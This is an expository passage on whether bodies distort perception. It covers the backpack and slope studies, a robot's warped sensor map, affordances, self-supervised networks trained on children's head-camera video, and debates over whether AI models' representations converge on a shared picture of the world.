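The distortion version predicts that a change in someone's body will change how a scene looks, even if the scene stays the same. In 1999 Mukul Bhalla and Dennis Proffitt reported such an effect. They asked people to judge the slope of a hill by estimating it in degrees, by adjusting a small model of a slope to match, and by tilting a board with a hand they could not see. Some people wore a backpack weighing between a sixth and a fifth of their own weight. They judged the hill to be steeper than people without a pack did when they used degrees or the model, but not when they used the board.

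Bhalla and Proffitt reported that tiredness, low fitness and old age also made hills look steeper. Their experiment on age compared 32 people aged 60 to 87 with 300 students. According to Behavioral Scientist's *When a Theory is Too Good to Be True*, such an effect might be useful because climbing with a heavy pack burns more energy, and a hill that looks steeper would prepare the walker for the extra effort.

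A simpler explanation is that people who are given a heavy pack and then asked to estimate a slope can more or less tell what the experiment is about, and this influences their answers. In *Who Is Being Deceived?*, Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009) told some participants that the pack held equipment for recording muscle activity. These participants' estimates were no different from those of people without a pack. The highest estimates came from participants who had not been told this, guessed that the experimenters expected the pack to affect them, and thought that it had.

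This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants who guessed correctly were not a random group. They may have guessed correctly because the slope looked steeper to them, although it is hard to see how they could have known that unless they had first seen it without the pack. The cover story result is better evidence, because the story changed what participants believed about the pack without changing its weight.

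Judgements of distance show the same pattern. Russell and Durgin (2008), in *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort*, found that a heavy pack had no effect when they described it as part of a virtual-reality system. Without this explanation, the pack increased distance estimates only among women, as they had predicted from an earlier experiment with a male experimenter. In a similar experiment, *Trapped in a tight spot* found that people wearing a padded glove that widened the hand judged a gap to be narrower even when they did not intend to put their hand through it. With a cover story, the effect disappeared even when they did intend to. If the gap had looked narrower because it was harder to pass through, the effect should have appeared when people intended to put their hand through it and disappeared when they did not.

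Participants do not always go along with what they think a researcher wants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* notes that earlier research found consistent demand effects only in small groups of students tested in person, and when the hints about what the researcher wanted were especially strong. But the backpack experiments fit that description, so demand effects may have influenced their results.

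In *How “Paternalistic” Is Spatial Perception?*, Chaz Firestone makes the more basic objection that wearing a backpack couldn't make hills look steeper. One of his reasons is that a hill doesn't seem to get steeper when we put on a heavy pack and look at it again. The distortion would also be a poor way to discourage climbing. A walker could see the slope correctly and take her tiredness into account when deciding whether to climb. If tiredness changed the slope she saw, she might misjudge where to put her feet or which way a dropped bottle would roll.

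Firestone and Brian Scholl tested a claim of this kind. In an earlier experiment, people holding a long rod across their bodies had reported that a doorway-like gap looked narrower. They showed how wide it looked by having someone adjust a tape measure. Firestone and Scholl replaced the tape with a second gap, which people adjusted to match the first. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have narrowed both equally and left the match unaffected. The effect remained, so it could not have come from how the gaps looked. In a wider 2016 review, Firestone and Scholl argued that most reports of beliefs, desires or abilities changing what people see have similar flaws. Some researchers mistook a judgement for a perception, for example, and others overlooked differences in attention or in the image itself.

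The most systematic review of the evidence on bodily states, *Does who I am and what I feel determine what I see* (MacIntyre, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2022), reaches a more cautious conclusion. It covered 68 experiments with 3,195 participants and found mixed evidence about heavy loads. Age and blood sugar had more consistent effects. Distances looked longer and hills steeper to people who were older or had lower blood sugar. But every experiment had a high risk of bias. Durgin and his colleagues repeated one of the blood-sugar experiments on a real hill and concluded that the requirement to wear a backpack, also part of the procedure, might explain most of the change in judgements. Comparisons by age avoid this problem, but older people differ from students in many other ways, including their eyesight. *Do Individual Differences and Aging Effects in the Estimation of Geographical Slant*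 points out that Bhalla and Proffitt's experiment on fitness did not separate the effect of fitness from that of sex.

Even if wearing a heavy backpack really does make hills look steeper, that would barely support the objection as it applies to development. It would show that a temporary burden changes an adult's perception, but not that growing up in a particular body had wired the adult's brain to see slopes wrongly.

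People misjudge slopes even when they carry nothing. In Proffitt's earlier experiments, they typically judged a 5-degree hill to be about 20 degrees. Frank Durgin and Zhi Li have suggested that the visual system exaggerates small angles because this lets it distinguish them more finely, as a map-maker might stretch the vertical scale of a cross-section to show low hills. If they are right, vision gets the angle wrong in a way that helps preserve the differences between slopes, which may make the error less serious.

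### What survives in a warped map

A robot shows more clearly how a body's sensors can warp its picture of space. Warutumo and wa Maina (2025), in *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System*, simulated a two-wheeled robot in an empty square arena with 10-metre sides. The robot had a compass and a ring of sixteen sensors that measured the distance to the walls over a limited range and in uneven steps. It chose a new random speed for each wheel every five seconds. Warutumo and wa Maina then compared the robot's positions with its sensor readings at each one.

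Straight lines across the arena became curves in the space of sensor readings, and a regular grid was stretched in some places and squeezed in others. But places close together in the arena tended to produce similar readings, at least without noise, and groups of neighbouring points kept roughly the same arrangement. When the researchers grouped the readings for a given compass direction by similarity, the best number of groups was four, each mostly from places near the same wall.

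Consider just one sensor, facing a wall at distance d metres, and suppose that its reading is

s = 1 / (1 + d).

At 1, 2 and 3 metres, the readings are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25. The steps between readings are no longer equal, but the order is right and every distance has its own reading, so the robot could recover the distance exactly from d = 1/s − 1. Places can also be recovered after any continuous warping that never gives two of them the same reading. Such a warping can change every length and angle, but it preserves which places are neighbours.

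Noise makes the squeezed regions more of a problem. If the reading is off by a small amount e, the estimate of a distance d will be off by about e(1 + d)². With e = 0.01, the error is about 4 cm at 1 metre and 25 cm at 4 metres. This fits the researchers' observation that when they added noise, similar readings often came from places far apart.

A limited range is worse, because it removes differences. If a robot relies on two sensors that face opposite walls and register nothing beyond 4 metres, it cannot determine where it is in the 2-metre strip down the middle of the room. The compass is also essential, because a square room looks the same after a quarter turn. Without a compass, the robot's distance readings would be identical in four different places. A sensor therefore does much more harm by merging different places than by stretching the space between them.

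Some errors would be undetectable even with perfect sensors. Windridge and Thill point out that a robot has to take its motor commands for granted when it builds a map. If its "left" and "right" commands were swapped from the start, and its sensors swapped to match, it would build a mirror image of the room. All the distances would be correct, and the robot would never hit an unexpected obstacle.

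Warutumo and wa Maina's experiment shows that the signals available to a simple body contain usable information about the shape of its surroundings, in a distorted form. It does not show, as they conclude, that the robot learned a representation that allowed it to navigate, because the robot moved at random throughout and the researchers, not the robot, found the four groups. The distortion is evidence for warping, but it came from the sensors and the geometry of the room rather than from needs, which the robot did not have.

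### Affordances as facts

James Gibson, the psychologist who introduced the idea of an affordance, did not think perception required inner representations. As Kliesch explains, he held that animals perceive directly what they can do. But people who believe in representations can still use his account of affordances. For Gibson, an affordance is a fact about an animal and its surroundings together, and it does not change with what the animal wants. A postbox is a place to post a letter even for someone who has no letter to post. The pessimist's phrase "needs and actions" therefore combines an animal's needs, which may change within the hour, with what its body can do with an object, which usually stays the same for much longer.

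We can write one affordance as a relation. A thing x is reachable by an animal a when

D(x, a) ≤ r(a),

where D(x, a) is the distance between them and r(a) is how far the animal can reach. A toy 50 cm away is not reachable by an infant who can reach 30 cm, but it is reachable by a mother who can reach 70 cm. If the infant represents the toy as "not reachable by me" and the mother represents it as "reachable by me", they are both right. Their representations differ because the facts they represent differ.

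An animal can also use facts like these to learn about the world apart from its body. If the infant crawls 25 cm closer and can now grasp the toy, the toy must have been between 30 and 55 cm from where the infant started. The infant has measured the distance with its arm, and a few more attempts from different places would narrow the range.

People can judge affordances accurately, even though affordances are relative to their bodies. In 1984 William Warren showed tall and short men pictures of stairs and asked which ones they could climb without using their hands. The tall men accepted higher steps, but in both groups the limit was about 0.88 times leg length, very close to the limit Warren had calculated from the mechanics of climbing.

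Perspectival realism extends this idea to knowledge in general. It holds that we always know the world from some perspective, but that what we know can still be true. Ronald Giere, who defended a view of this kind for science, used colour vision as his model. People with two kinds of colour receptor see fewer colour differences between surfaces than people with three, but each group can be right or wrong about what it sees. This position keeps the most plausible part of the enactive view, that all perception is from some perspective, while still holding that different perspectives are of the same world.

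### When a relation passes for a property

The reply from affordances works only if the animal represents the relation as a relation. In John Locke's example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water. As with the sense of heat that Akins discusses, both feelings can be accurate about how the water is affecting each hand, but they can't both be accurate about the water's temperature. Most people would say that the water itself feels warm or cool, which suggests that they mistake the relation for a property of the water.

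Sweetness, one of Mendelovici's examples of a possible consistent mistake, may be similar. Sugar tastes sweet to people but not to cats, which lack a working receptor for it, yet people may think sweetness belongs to the sugar, as its weight does, rather than depending on the taster. Such mistakes can easily last because they cause no trouble among animals with similar bodies, such as a family in which everyone finds sugar sweet.

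This distinction matters when bodies differ or change. A child has reason to ask her father for a jar on a high shelf only if she sees the shelf as out of reach for her, rather than for everyone. Kliesch thinks infants perceive other people as enabling them to do things they could not do alone. If so, even infants do not treat every limit of their own bodies as a limit of the world. But an infant could also learn that crying brings the jar without understanding reach. Adults can still mistake a change in their bodies for a change in the world, as when someone returns to a childhood classroom and feels as if it has shrunk.

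The reply can also go wrong by making accuracy too easy. Suppose a backpack did make a hill look steeper. A defender of perception could say the walker's experience is accurate because it represents how hard the hill would be to climb with the pack. But the experimenters asked for the slope, and many of the answers were in degrees. The defender needs an independent reason to think the walker's perception represents the difficulty of the climb, such as what she uses it for or which discoveries would lead her to correct it.

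Daoust would avoid the problem by changing what accuracy means. She points out that perception rarely matches the physical size, shape or colour of things exactly, so anyone who requires an exact match must conclude that we misperceive almost everything. Following Gibson, she proposes to judge accuracy by how useful a perception is to an animal with particular needs, goals and surroundings. But a perception that falls slightly short of a match, as the constancies often do, can still be nearly accurate. And if accurate perceptions are just the useful ones, as she proposes, it no longer makes sense to ask whether a brain that developed to be useful also represents things as they are. The judgements of Warren's men were useful because they were right about the stairs and their own legs, which is a reason to keep usefulness and accuracy separate.

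The evidence best supports the selection version of the objection. An animal's body limits what it can learn about, and the animal can go badly wrong when it explains what it perceives without the facts it has missed. There is also good evidence that perception distorts quantities such as slope, but little reliable evidence that the distortion follows people's needs. The version that denies an independent world goes further than any experiment supports, and it is hard to reconcile with how well the perspectives of different bodies fit together in space. A pessimist can still point to cases in which a creature mistakes a relation for a property, because these errors come from having a body and usefulness alone would not correct them. They are most likely in a creature that has known only its own body and others like it.

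## Neural networks trained on infant-like experience

With an artificial neural network, researchers can change the video it learns from, its starting structure, or the camera's movements, while keeping the other two the same. They can't separate these influences as cleanly in a young animal, because they can't raise a child without a body or give a kitten a cortex with a different inherited layout. The optimist thinks early perception comes mostly from regular input, and the pessimist thinks the body determines what that input can teach. Both claims imply something about what a network will fail to learn when one ingredient is missing.

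### How researchers run these experiments

The experiments begin with first-person video. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of video from cameras that infants wore on their heads for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Other researchers simulate such video by moving a virtual camera around a virtual room.

The researchers then train a network on the video by self-supervised learning. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, its representation of that frame. In contrastive learning, one common method, training brings together the representations of frames that belong together, such as two moments a fraction of a second apart, and pushes other frames away. For each frame, training reduces the quantity

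loss = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the frame and its partner, each s⁻ is its similarity to an unrelated frame, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Researchers usually also alter the frames at random, for example by cropping them or changing their colours.

After training, the researchers freeze the network's connections and test what it has learned. Often they train a readout, a simple classifier that learns from labelled pictures to name objects using only the frozen representation. A good score means that the representation contains the information needed to name the objects, but not that it represents them correctly, because the labels would let a readout succeed even if the network's "pebble" and "beetle" states were swapped. Researchers can learn more by checking which objects the network treats as similar, or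 by comparing its predicted next frame with the actual one.

### Learning from one child's video

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020), an early study of this kind, reported that networks could learn visual categories from such recordings with general-purpose methods. For *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained a separate network on video from each of the three SAYCam children. Across nine tasks, such as naming objects and recognising places, the network trained on 194 hours of one boy's video reached on average 70 per cent of the score of a similar network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs. The networks for the other two children reached 65 and 67 per cent, and an untrained network reached 19 per cent.

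The boy's network learned, without any labels, to represent dogs as similar to other dogs and vehicles as similar to other vehicles. It was less good at separating objects from their backgrounds. Orhan and Lake suspect that a learner has to see objects against many backgrounds before it can ignore the background, because networks trained on a small part of ImageNet had the same weakness. A child who sees the cat only on the sofa is in a similar position to the goat that met wet rock mainly on steep ledges. A second network, trained to complete half-hidden pictures, could continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline but had trouble with details such as a dog's legs.

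The child's viewpoint gave no clear advantage. A network trained on 200 hours of video from cameras worn by adults scored 66 per cent, and one trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips scored 75 per cent. The tests may have been too broad to detect a benefit from toddlers' close-up views of toys, and the sets of video differed in many other ways. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) extended the approach from still frames to movement, and its networks could learn to recognise types of action from a few labelled examples.

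Networks can also learn some words from such video. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Vong and colleagues trained a network to match the speech in 61 hours of the boy's video with frames from the same moment. The network did well on 22 kinds of thing in the boy's video, but only modestly on 64 kinds in pictures from elsewhere. Vong and Lake repeated the experiment for all three children with about 266,000 automatically transcribed utterances. Networks trained on each child's data learned to connect words with things, and some of this learning carried over to the other children's videos.

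In both experiments, the visual part of the network first learned from video alone, and the researchers froze nearly all of it before introducing words. The network therefore had to attach words to distinctions it could already make. This supports the optimist's premise that early visual learning can happen without language. In a simulation by Jochen Triesch's group in Frankfurt, a network also learned words despite a good deal of noise. Bernstein Network's *An artificial baby learns to speak* (2025) explains that the simulated caregiver often talked about something the child was not looking at, as real caregivers do about half the time. The network still learned, and constant comments from the caregiver helped little.

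### What the camera inherits from the child

The networks trained on SAYCam have no bodies, but they learned from video shaped by a child's movements. The head camera pointed wherever the boy's head pointed as he turned towards voices, carried toys to the light and looked again at whatever interested him. Orhan and Lake acknowledge that the child had already partly structured the video their networks learned from. Training these networks therefore does not establish that learning to see is possible without a body.

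Comparing this video with other material does not remove the problem, because adults who wear cameras also choose where to look, and photographers tend to center their subjects. Researchers have to control the camera's path to find out what the movements themselves contribute.

### From colour to shape

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained neural networks on the visual experience of a simulated newborn chick. They used transformers, which divide an image into patches and have to learn how the patches are related without information about which ones are neighbours. The networks had one, three, six or nine layers. The contrastive training treated frames within about a third of a second of each other as belonging together.

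To test the networks, the researchers made 16 objects by combining four shapes with four colours. A network's colour score was the average similarity between its representations of objects that shared a colour, and its shape score was the same average for objects that shared a shape. Untrained networks had colour scores of about 0.90 and shape scores of about 0.07. Orhan and Lake found that their untrained network also matched pictures mainly by overall colour. Random connections probably preserve the similarities already present in the raw pixels.

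Pandey and colleagues first trained the networks on video from head cameras worn by graduate students. The six-layer network's scores changed to 0.71 for shape and 0.21 for colour, and the three- and nine-layer networks changed similarly. The smallest network still relied on colour. The larger networks also grouped more realistic objects by shape.

Video of student life contains thousands of objects, so this experiment could not show which experiences mattered. Justin Wood's earlier work with newborn chicks offered a harder test. He raised them in white chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one on a screen. It turned continuously and had two faces, each with its own colour and shape. The chicks still came to recognise things by shape, which seemed strong evidence that this ability is innate.

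Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and moved a simulated chick around it. The chick went to a random place while facing the object, moved its head in all directions for 9.5 seconds, then went to another place. They collected 80,000 images at ten per second, a little over two hours of video, and trained each network on all of them 100 times. They then changed what the simulated chick could see without changing the number of images. The table gives each network's shape score followed by its colour score. The last column is for a convolutional network, which has more built-in structure.

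| What the simulated chick saw | Six-layer transformer | Three-layer transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.78 |
| Views from free movement | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| The same views in random order | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.14 / 0.84 |
| No head movements | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
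| Jumps between places, with no views on the way | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| Jumps, but never to one side | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
| Jumps, but never nearer or farther | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.03 |

The six-layer network came to group objects by shape after seeing only one object in one room, but it needed a variety of views. Without head movements, or with a restricted choice of places, it largely stopped relying on colour but did not start relying on shape. The nine-layer network behaved the same way.

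The three-layer network was less consistent, and performed best when the simulated chick never moved nearer or farther. Pandey and colleagues therefore trained ten more copies in that condition, of which four developed shape perception, and ten more with free movement, of which nine did. If the two conditions were equivalent, a gap that large would occur about one time in 17, so the evidence that varied views help is weaker for this network.

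Shuffling the same images prevented every network from learning shape. The training rule treats frames close together in time as showing the same thing, which is no longer true after shuffling. Slow change over time also allowed the learner in the stones example to separate sunlight from paleness. In both cases, the learner can get the answer from the input only if its rule uses how the input changes over time.

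The convolutional network needed much less variety. It applies the same small feature detectors across the whole image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each place. Varied views were therefore decisive only for networks that began with little built-in structure. Pandey and colleagues think that the brain's basic learning method is closer to a transformer's, but they also suggest that it produces something like a convolutional network before birth. If they are right, a chick may hatch with enough structure to need fewer views than their transformers did. This is more plausible because retinal waves help to lay out maps of neighbouring points before a mouse's eyes open.

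In these experiments, the body contributes a moving point of view, which a camera on a motorised arm could also have supplied. The networks received images but no copy of the commands that moved the simulated chick's head, so they could not tell their own movement from the object's. This made them more like the passenger kittens in Held and Hein's carousel than the kittens that walked. Grouping objects by shape apparently does not require reafference, though guiding a paw might.

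### Why the networks gave up colour

The results depended on random changes to the images as well as on varied views. The training program made such changes in all the experiments with the simulated chick, and the changes to colour mattered most. When Pandey and colleagues trained the six-layer network on the students' video without any changes, it scored 0.05 for shape and 0.92 for colour. Blurring, cropping or flipping the frames made no real difference. Randomly changing their colours raised the shape score to 0.81, and turning some frames grey raised it to 0.79.

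The contrastive loss helps to explain this. Suppose the network compares a frame with its partner and three unrelated frames, and τ is 0.5. If only the partner has the same colour, a network that relies on colour can give it a similarity of 1 and the others 0. Its loss is −ln[e²/(e² + 3)], or about 0.34. A network that relies on shape can reach the same loss, so if a network starts out relying on colour, switching to shape would not lower the loss. If the researchers recolour every frame at random, colour no longer identifies the partner. A network that relies on colour can then do no better than treat all four frames alike, with a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, while a network that relies on shape can still reach 0.34.

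By changing the colours, the researchers in effect trained the network to ignore colour. Because someone who already knew which feature mattered chose these changes, an optimist cannot claim that the network learned from the world with little human help.

Pandey and colleagues propose that the eye could have the same effect. The receptors that distinguish colours are most densely packed at the centre of the human retina, and receptors that do not dominate the rest. The researchers removed all the other alterations and passed the students' video through a filter that kept colour only in a central disc. In images 320 pixels wide, a disc with a radius of 7.5 pixels gave the six-layer network a shape score of 0.61 and a colour score of 0.35. With a radius of 30 pixels, the scores were 0.02 and 0.98. The video, network and training rule were the same in both cases, so the size of the disc caused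 the difference in what the network learned.

The filter's resemblance to a human eye may matter less than it seems, because the network did slightly better, with scores of 0.72 and 0.23, when the filter removed all the colour. The simplest interpretation is that any eye that makes colour an unreliable cue will push this kind of learner towards shape. People also see some colour away from the centre of view. When the three-layer network was trained with a more realistic filter, with blurred edges and a centre that followed movement, shape and colour tied at 0.44 on the original objects, but shape was ahead on two other sets.

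A network that groups objects by shape does not necessarily represent them more accurately than one that groups them by colour. Two red objects share a real similarity, to which the trained networks give hardly any weight. But an object's apparent colour changes with the light, while its shape usually stays the same, so shape is often a better guide to what the object is. The scores came from one picture of each object, so a network could score well by matching flat outlines. However, maps of the networks' representations that used 29 pictures of each object as it turned also showed groups based on shape.

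### Physical reasoning from children's video

Predicting what will happen if someone pushes an object requires more than recognising its shape. In *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences*, Aw, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks to make such predictions using about 800 hours of BabyView, a newer collection of children's head-camera video. Two components of the system had already been trained on other data, so its success does not show that the children's video was enough to learn this ability.

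Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network only on BabyView, using 868 hours of video from 34 children. The network receives one whole frame and a random tenth of the patches from another frame 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later, and has to predict the missing patches. The visible patches contain too little detail to show what things look like, so the network has to get their appearance from the first frame and use the patches to infer how those things and the camera have moved.

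The researchers then test the network by altering its input. To find an object's boundaries, they shift one patch of it and see what else the network predicts will move. To judge depth, they give the network two pictures from slightly different positions, like the views of two eyes, and compare how far each point shifts. The network identified the farther of two points more than 90 per cent of the time.

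In the physical tests, a hand moves one or two objects and the network has to predict the result, such as an object holding together or something resting on a moving support being carried along. The network scored close to 100 per cent in most categories, and a version trained on only 132 hours from one child performed about as well. But the tests were lenient. A prediction counted as correct if it was more like the true later frame than like the starting frame, so the network could pass even if it got the details wrong.

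Shifting a patch resembles the experiment of moving a stone into the shade, but it affects only the network's prediction, not the world. If a child's cup had only ever moved together with a hand, the network might predict that the two would always move together, and shifting a patch of the cup would not correct that prediction. The child could test it by putting the cup down and seeing whether the hand still moves with it.

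How much a network learned from the children's video also depended on its design. Aw and colleagues trained other versions that saw equal parts of both frames, and these did much worse. Performance also fell when they replaced their tests with simpler comparisons of features. V-JEPA 2, a network that predicts abstract features of the hidden parts of a video, did well on the physical tests after its usual training on a large collection of video, but not after training on BabyView.

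Aw and colleagues call their position a form of "architectural nativism". They think evolution could have supplied the network's structure, its learning rule and the procedures for reading out its answers, while experience supplied everything the network learned about objects. This challenges nativists who hold that infants inherit concepts such as solidity. It also undermines the optimist's claim that learning from input requires little inherited structure.

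### Whether the order of experience matters

According to a summary of research at Indiana University, the scenes an infant sees change slowly in the first months, then become faster and more varied as the infant sits, reaches and crawls. The researchers trained networks on these stages in their natural order and in reversed or disrupted orders, and compared the results. They conclude that slow early scenes may give a learner a useful start, but the summary does not give the size of the benefit.

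Aw and colleagues found that the order of the training video had little effect on a network's performance. They trained a network on a single pass through one child's video, from the youngest age to the oldest, mixing clips only within periods of up to a day. This resembles the child's own experience, since a child lives through each day only once and in order. The network performed about as well as one trained on the same video without regard to age.

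These findings may be compatible. The child in the second experiment was nine months old when the recordings began, so the slow early months were missing, and the researchers did not try the reverse order. The benefit of starting with blurred images also varied with what the network had to recognise. More fundamentally, these networks lack the critical period that infants have. In terms of Oja's rule, η never falls to nearly zero, so later experience can keep revising what the network learned earlier. Order should matter more in a brain that fixes some of its connections early, as in Daw's kittens, whose cells preferred the direction of movement the kittens had seen first.

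### How far networks are from infants

The widest gap is in judging whether an event is physically possible. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of SAYCam. They then gave it pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object ceasing to exist. The network was counted as right when its predictions were worse for the impossible video. It was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A larger network trained on over 1.7 million hours of other video scored 52 per cent, while people scored 96 per cent.

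This result is compatible with the success of Aw and colleagues. Their network predicts less than half a second ahead from two frames and has no memory of what went behind a screen, so they left object permanence out of their tests. Infants under one year old appear to notice when a hidden object fails to reappear, but the evidence is how long they look, a measure that Blumberg and Adolph warn against overinterpreting. The people who scored 96 per cent were not infants. We therefore don't know exactly how far these networks fall short of a baby, although they do far worse than older people.

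The comparison with children is even less direct for other abilities. The 70 per cent score of the boy's network is relative to another network's performance, not a child's. The BabyView network learned to judge depth early in training and to pick out whole objects much later, but Aw and colleagues caution that this order partly reflects how hard the tests were. They say researchers still need matched tests for children and networks.

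The differences in training could make the networks either better or worse learners than infants. The whole SAYCam collection amounts to only about 40 days of waking life, and it lacks touch and the feeling of movement, so a network with fuller experience might learn more. But Orhan and Lake point out that their networks learn by a method that real neurons probably cannot use, so they may learn more from the same video than a brain would. A network's success or failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether infants need innate concepts.

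Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by relating what they see to how they move. Some BabyView cameras recorded the motion of the child's head, and the earlier BabyView project used these recordings to train a network to predict how a scene would look after the head turned. The network received information about the movement but did not control it. Aw and colleagues propose that a future network could learn to choose its own test movements, which researchers could compare with the head and hand movements of the children in the videos.

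## Whether the representations of AI models can be trusted to track the world

The networks trained on children's video learned from at most several hundred hours of recordings. Large language and image models learn from much of what people have put on the internet, and many people now rely on their answers. Both arguments about early perception can be made about these models, but only in modified form.

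### Where the analogy holds

The optimist's claim that input sets the wiring fits a large model better than it fits an infant. Training usually starts from random connection strengths, so almost everything the model represents depends on its data, within the limits of its architecture. A language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next piece of text, and hunger and fear don't affect what it learns.

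The claim that goals, concepts and language do little to filter the input is much less plausible. A language model's input is itself language, so before the model can learn about a heron, someone has to see one, think it worth mentioning and have a word for it. Photographs depend less on concepts, but a person chose each subject and pointed the camera. Even a thermometer reading exists because people wanted to know the temperature and built an instrument for it. A model can therefore start with very few assumptions and still pick up many from its data.

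This kind of mediation can help. Editors correct mistakes, and a table of star positions is more accurate than an infant's view of the sky. But even a model that learns perfectly from people's records will reproduce their errors and omissions.

The pessimist's argument also changes for AI models. A model has no body to keep alive, but it learns from people who do, and who describe stairs as steep and water as warm from their own point of view. It also has a counterpart to fitness, because developers reward some outputs late in training and keep the versions that score well on tests.

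It is less clear that a model has representations at all, meaning inner states that can be accurate or inaccurate. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes natural information, statistical encoding and representation, which people often confuse. Smoke carries natural information about fire simply because the two occur together. A statistical encoding, such as a network's internal activity, compresses patterns in data. A representation in the full sense stands for something, the system uses it according to what it stands for, and the system itself can register it as mistaken. Wu thinks large language models perform well without clearly having representations in this full sense. Researchers can still find out whether a model's inner states carry information about something, and whether the model uses that information as it would if it were right about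 the world.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

One reason to be optimistic that AI models' representations track the world is that different models seem to be developing similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, text and pictures are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the things that cast them.

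To compare networks with different numbers of units, researchers look at the similarities between items, as Edelman's second-order standard suggests. If f(x) is the list of numbers a network produces for an item x, the similarity of two items is

K(x, y) = f(x) · f(y),

the sum of the products of their matching numbers. To compare an image network with a language network, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 most similar pictures according to the image network, and the 10 captions most similar to its caption according to the language network. If two of these belong to the same items, the score for that picture is 0.2. The overall score is the average.

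Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with image models. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. But the highest score between an image model and a language model was only about 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

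Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because few representations suit many tasks at once. Berke and colleagues' simulations support a similar idea, since agents with many different goals usually came to preserve the order of quantities. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are better at finding the best solution and tend toward simple ones.

They also prove convergence for an idealised case. Some contrastive networks learn to make the similarity of two things equal, apart from a constant, to

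ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together. The value is zero for unrelated things and higher for things that occur together more often than chance. If every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one description, and different events never produce the same one, networks trained on pictures and on text will learn the same similarities.

Actual records are more selective. Imagine 100 places along a coast, of which 20 are by the sea and 10 are rubbish tips. Gulls gather at eight of the seaside places and eight of the tips. The sea and gulls occur together 2.5 times as often as chance would predict, which gives a similarity of about 0.92. If nobody photographs the tips, the records cover 90 places, and all eight places with gulls are by the sea. The ratio rises to 4.5 and the similarity to 1.50. A network trained on the photographs and another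 trained on their captions would both learn the same similarity, 1.50, which overstates how closely gulls are associated with the sea.

Even with complete records, the proof covers only which things occur together, not what causes them. Because rotation leaves every K(x, y) unchanged, a network that represented stones by sunlight and paleness would perfectly match one that represented them by shining and cooling powers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one observation is unrealistic, since touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

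### Whether models really are converging

Later studies disagree about how much the representations of different networks converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. On measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, the similarity expected by chance grows with the ratio of units to test items. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks offer 576 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

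Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items, so that each picture has the wrong caption, and repeating the whole comparison many times. If c is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, and s is the real score, the corrected score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

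The agreement about neighbours may also be rougher than it sounds. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the 10 nearest neighbours of a car might include any picture of a vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared networks on up to 15 million pairs of images and captions. As the set grew, the agreement score between an image network and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large set, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Two image networks, or two language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets, so a larger set does not by itself remove all agreement.

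When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items as neighbours, the score hardly changed with the size of the set. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to a point, so missing descriptions don't explain all of the difference. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals with overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. They add that we should expect agreement about broad categories anyway, since internet text and images overlap.

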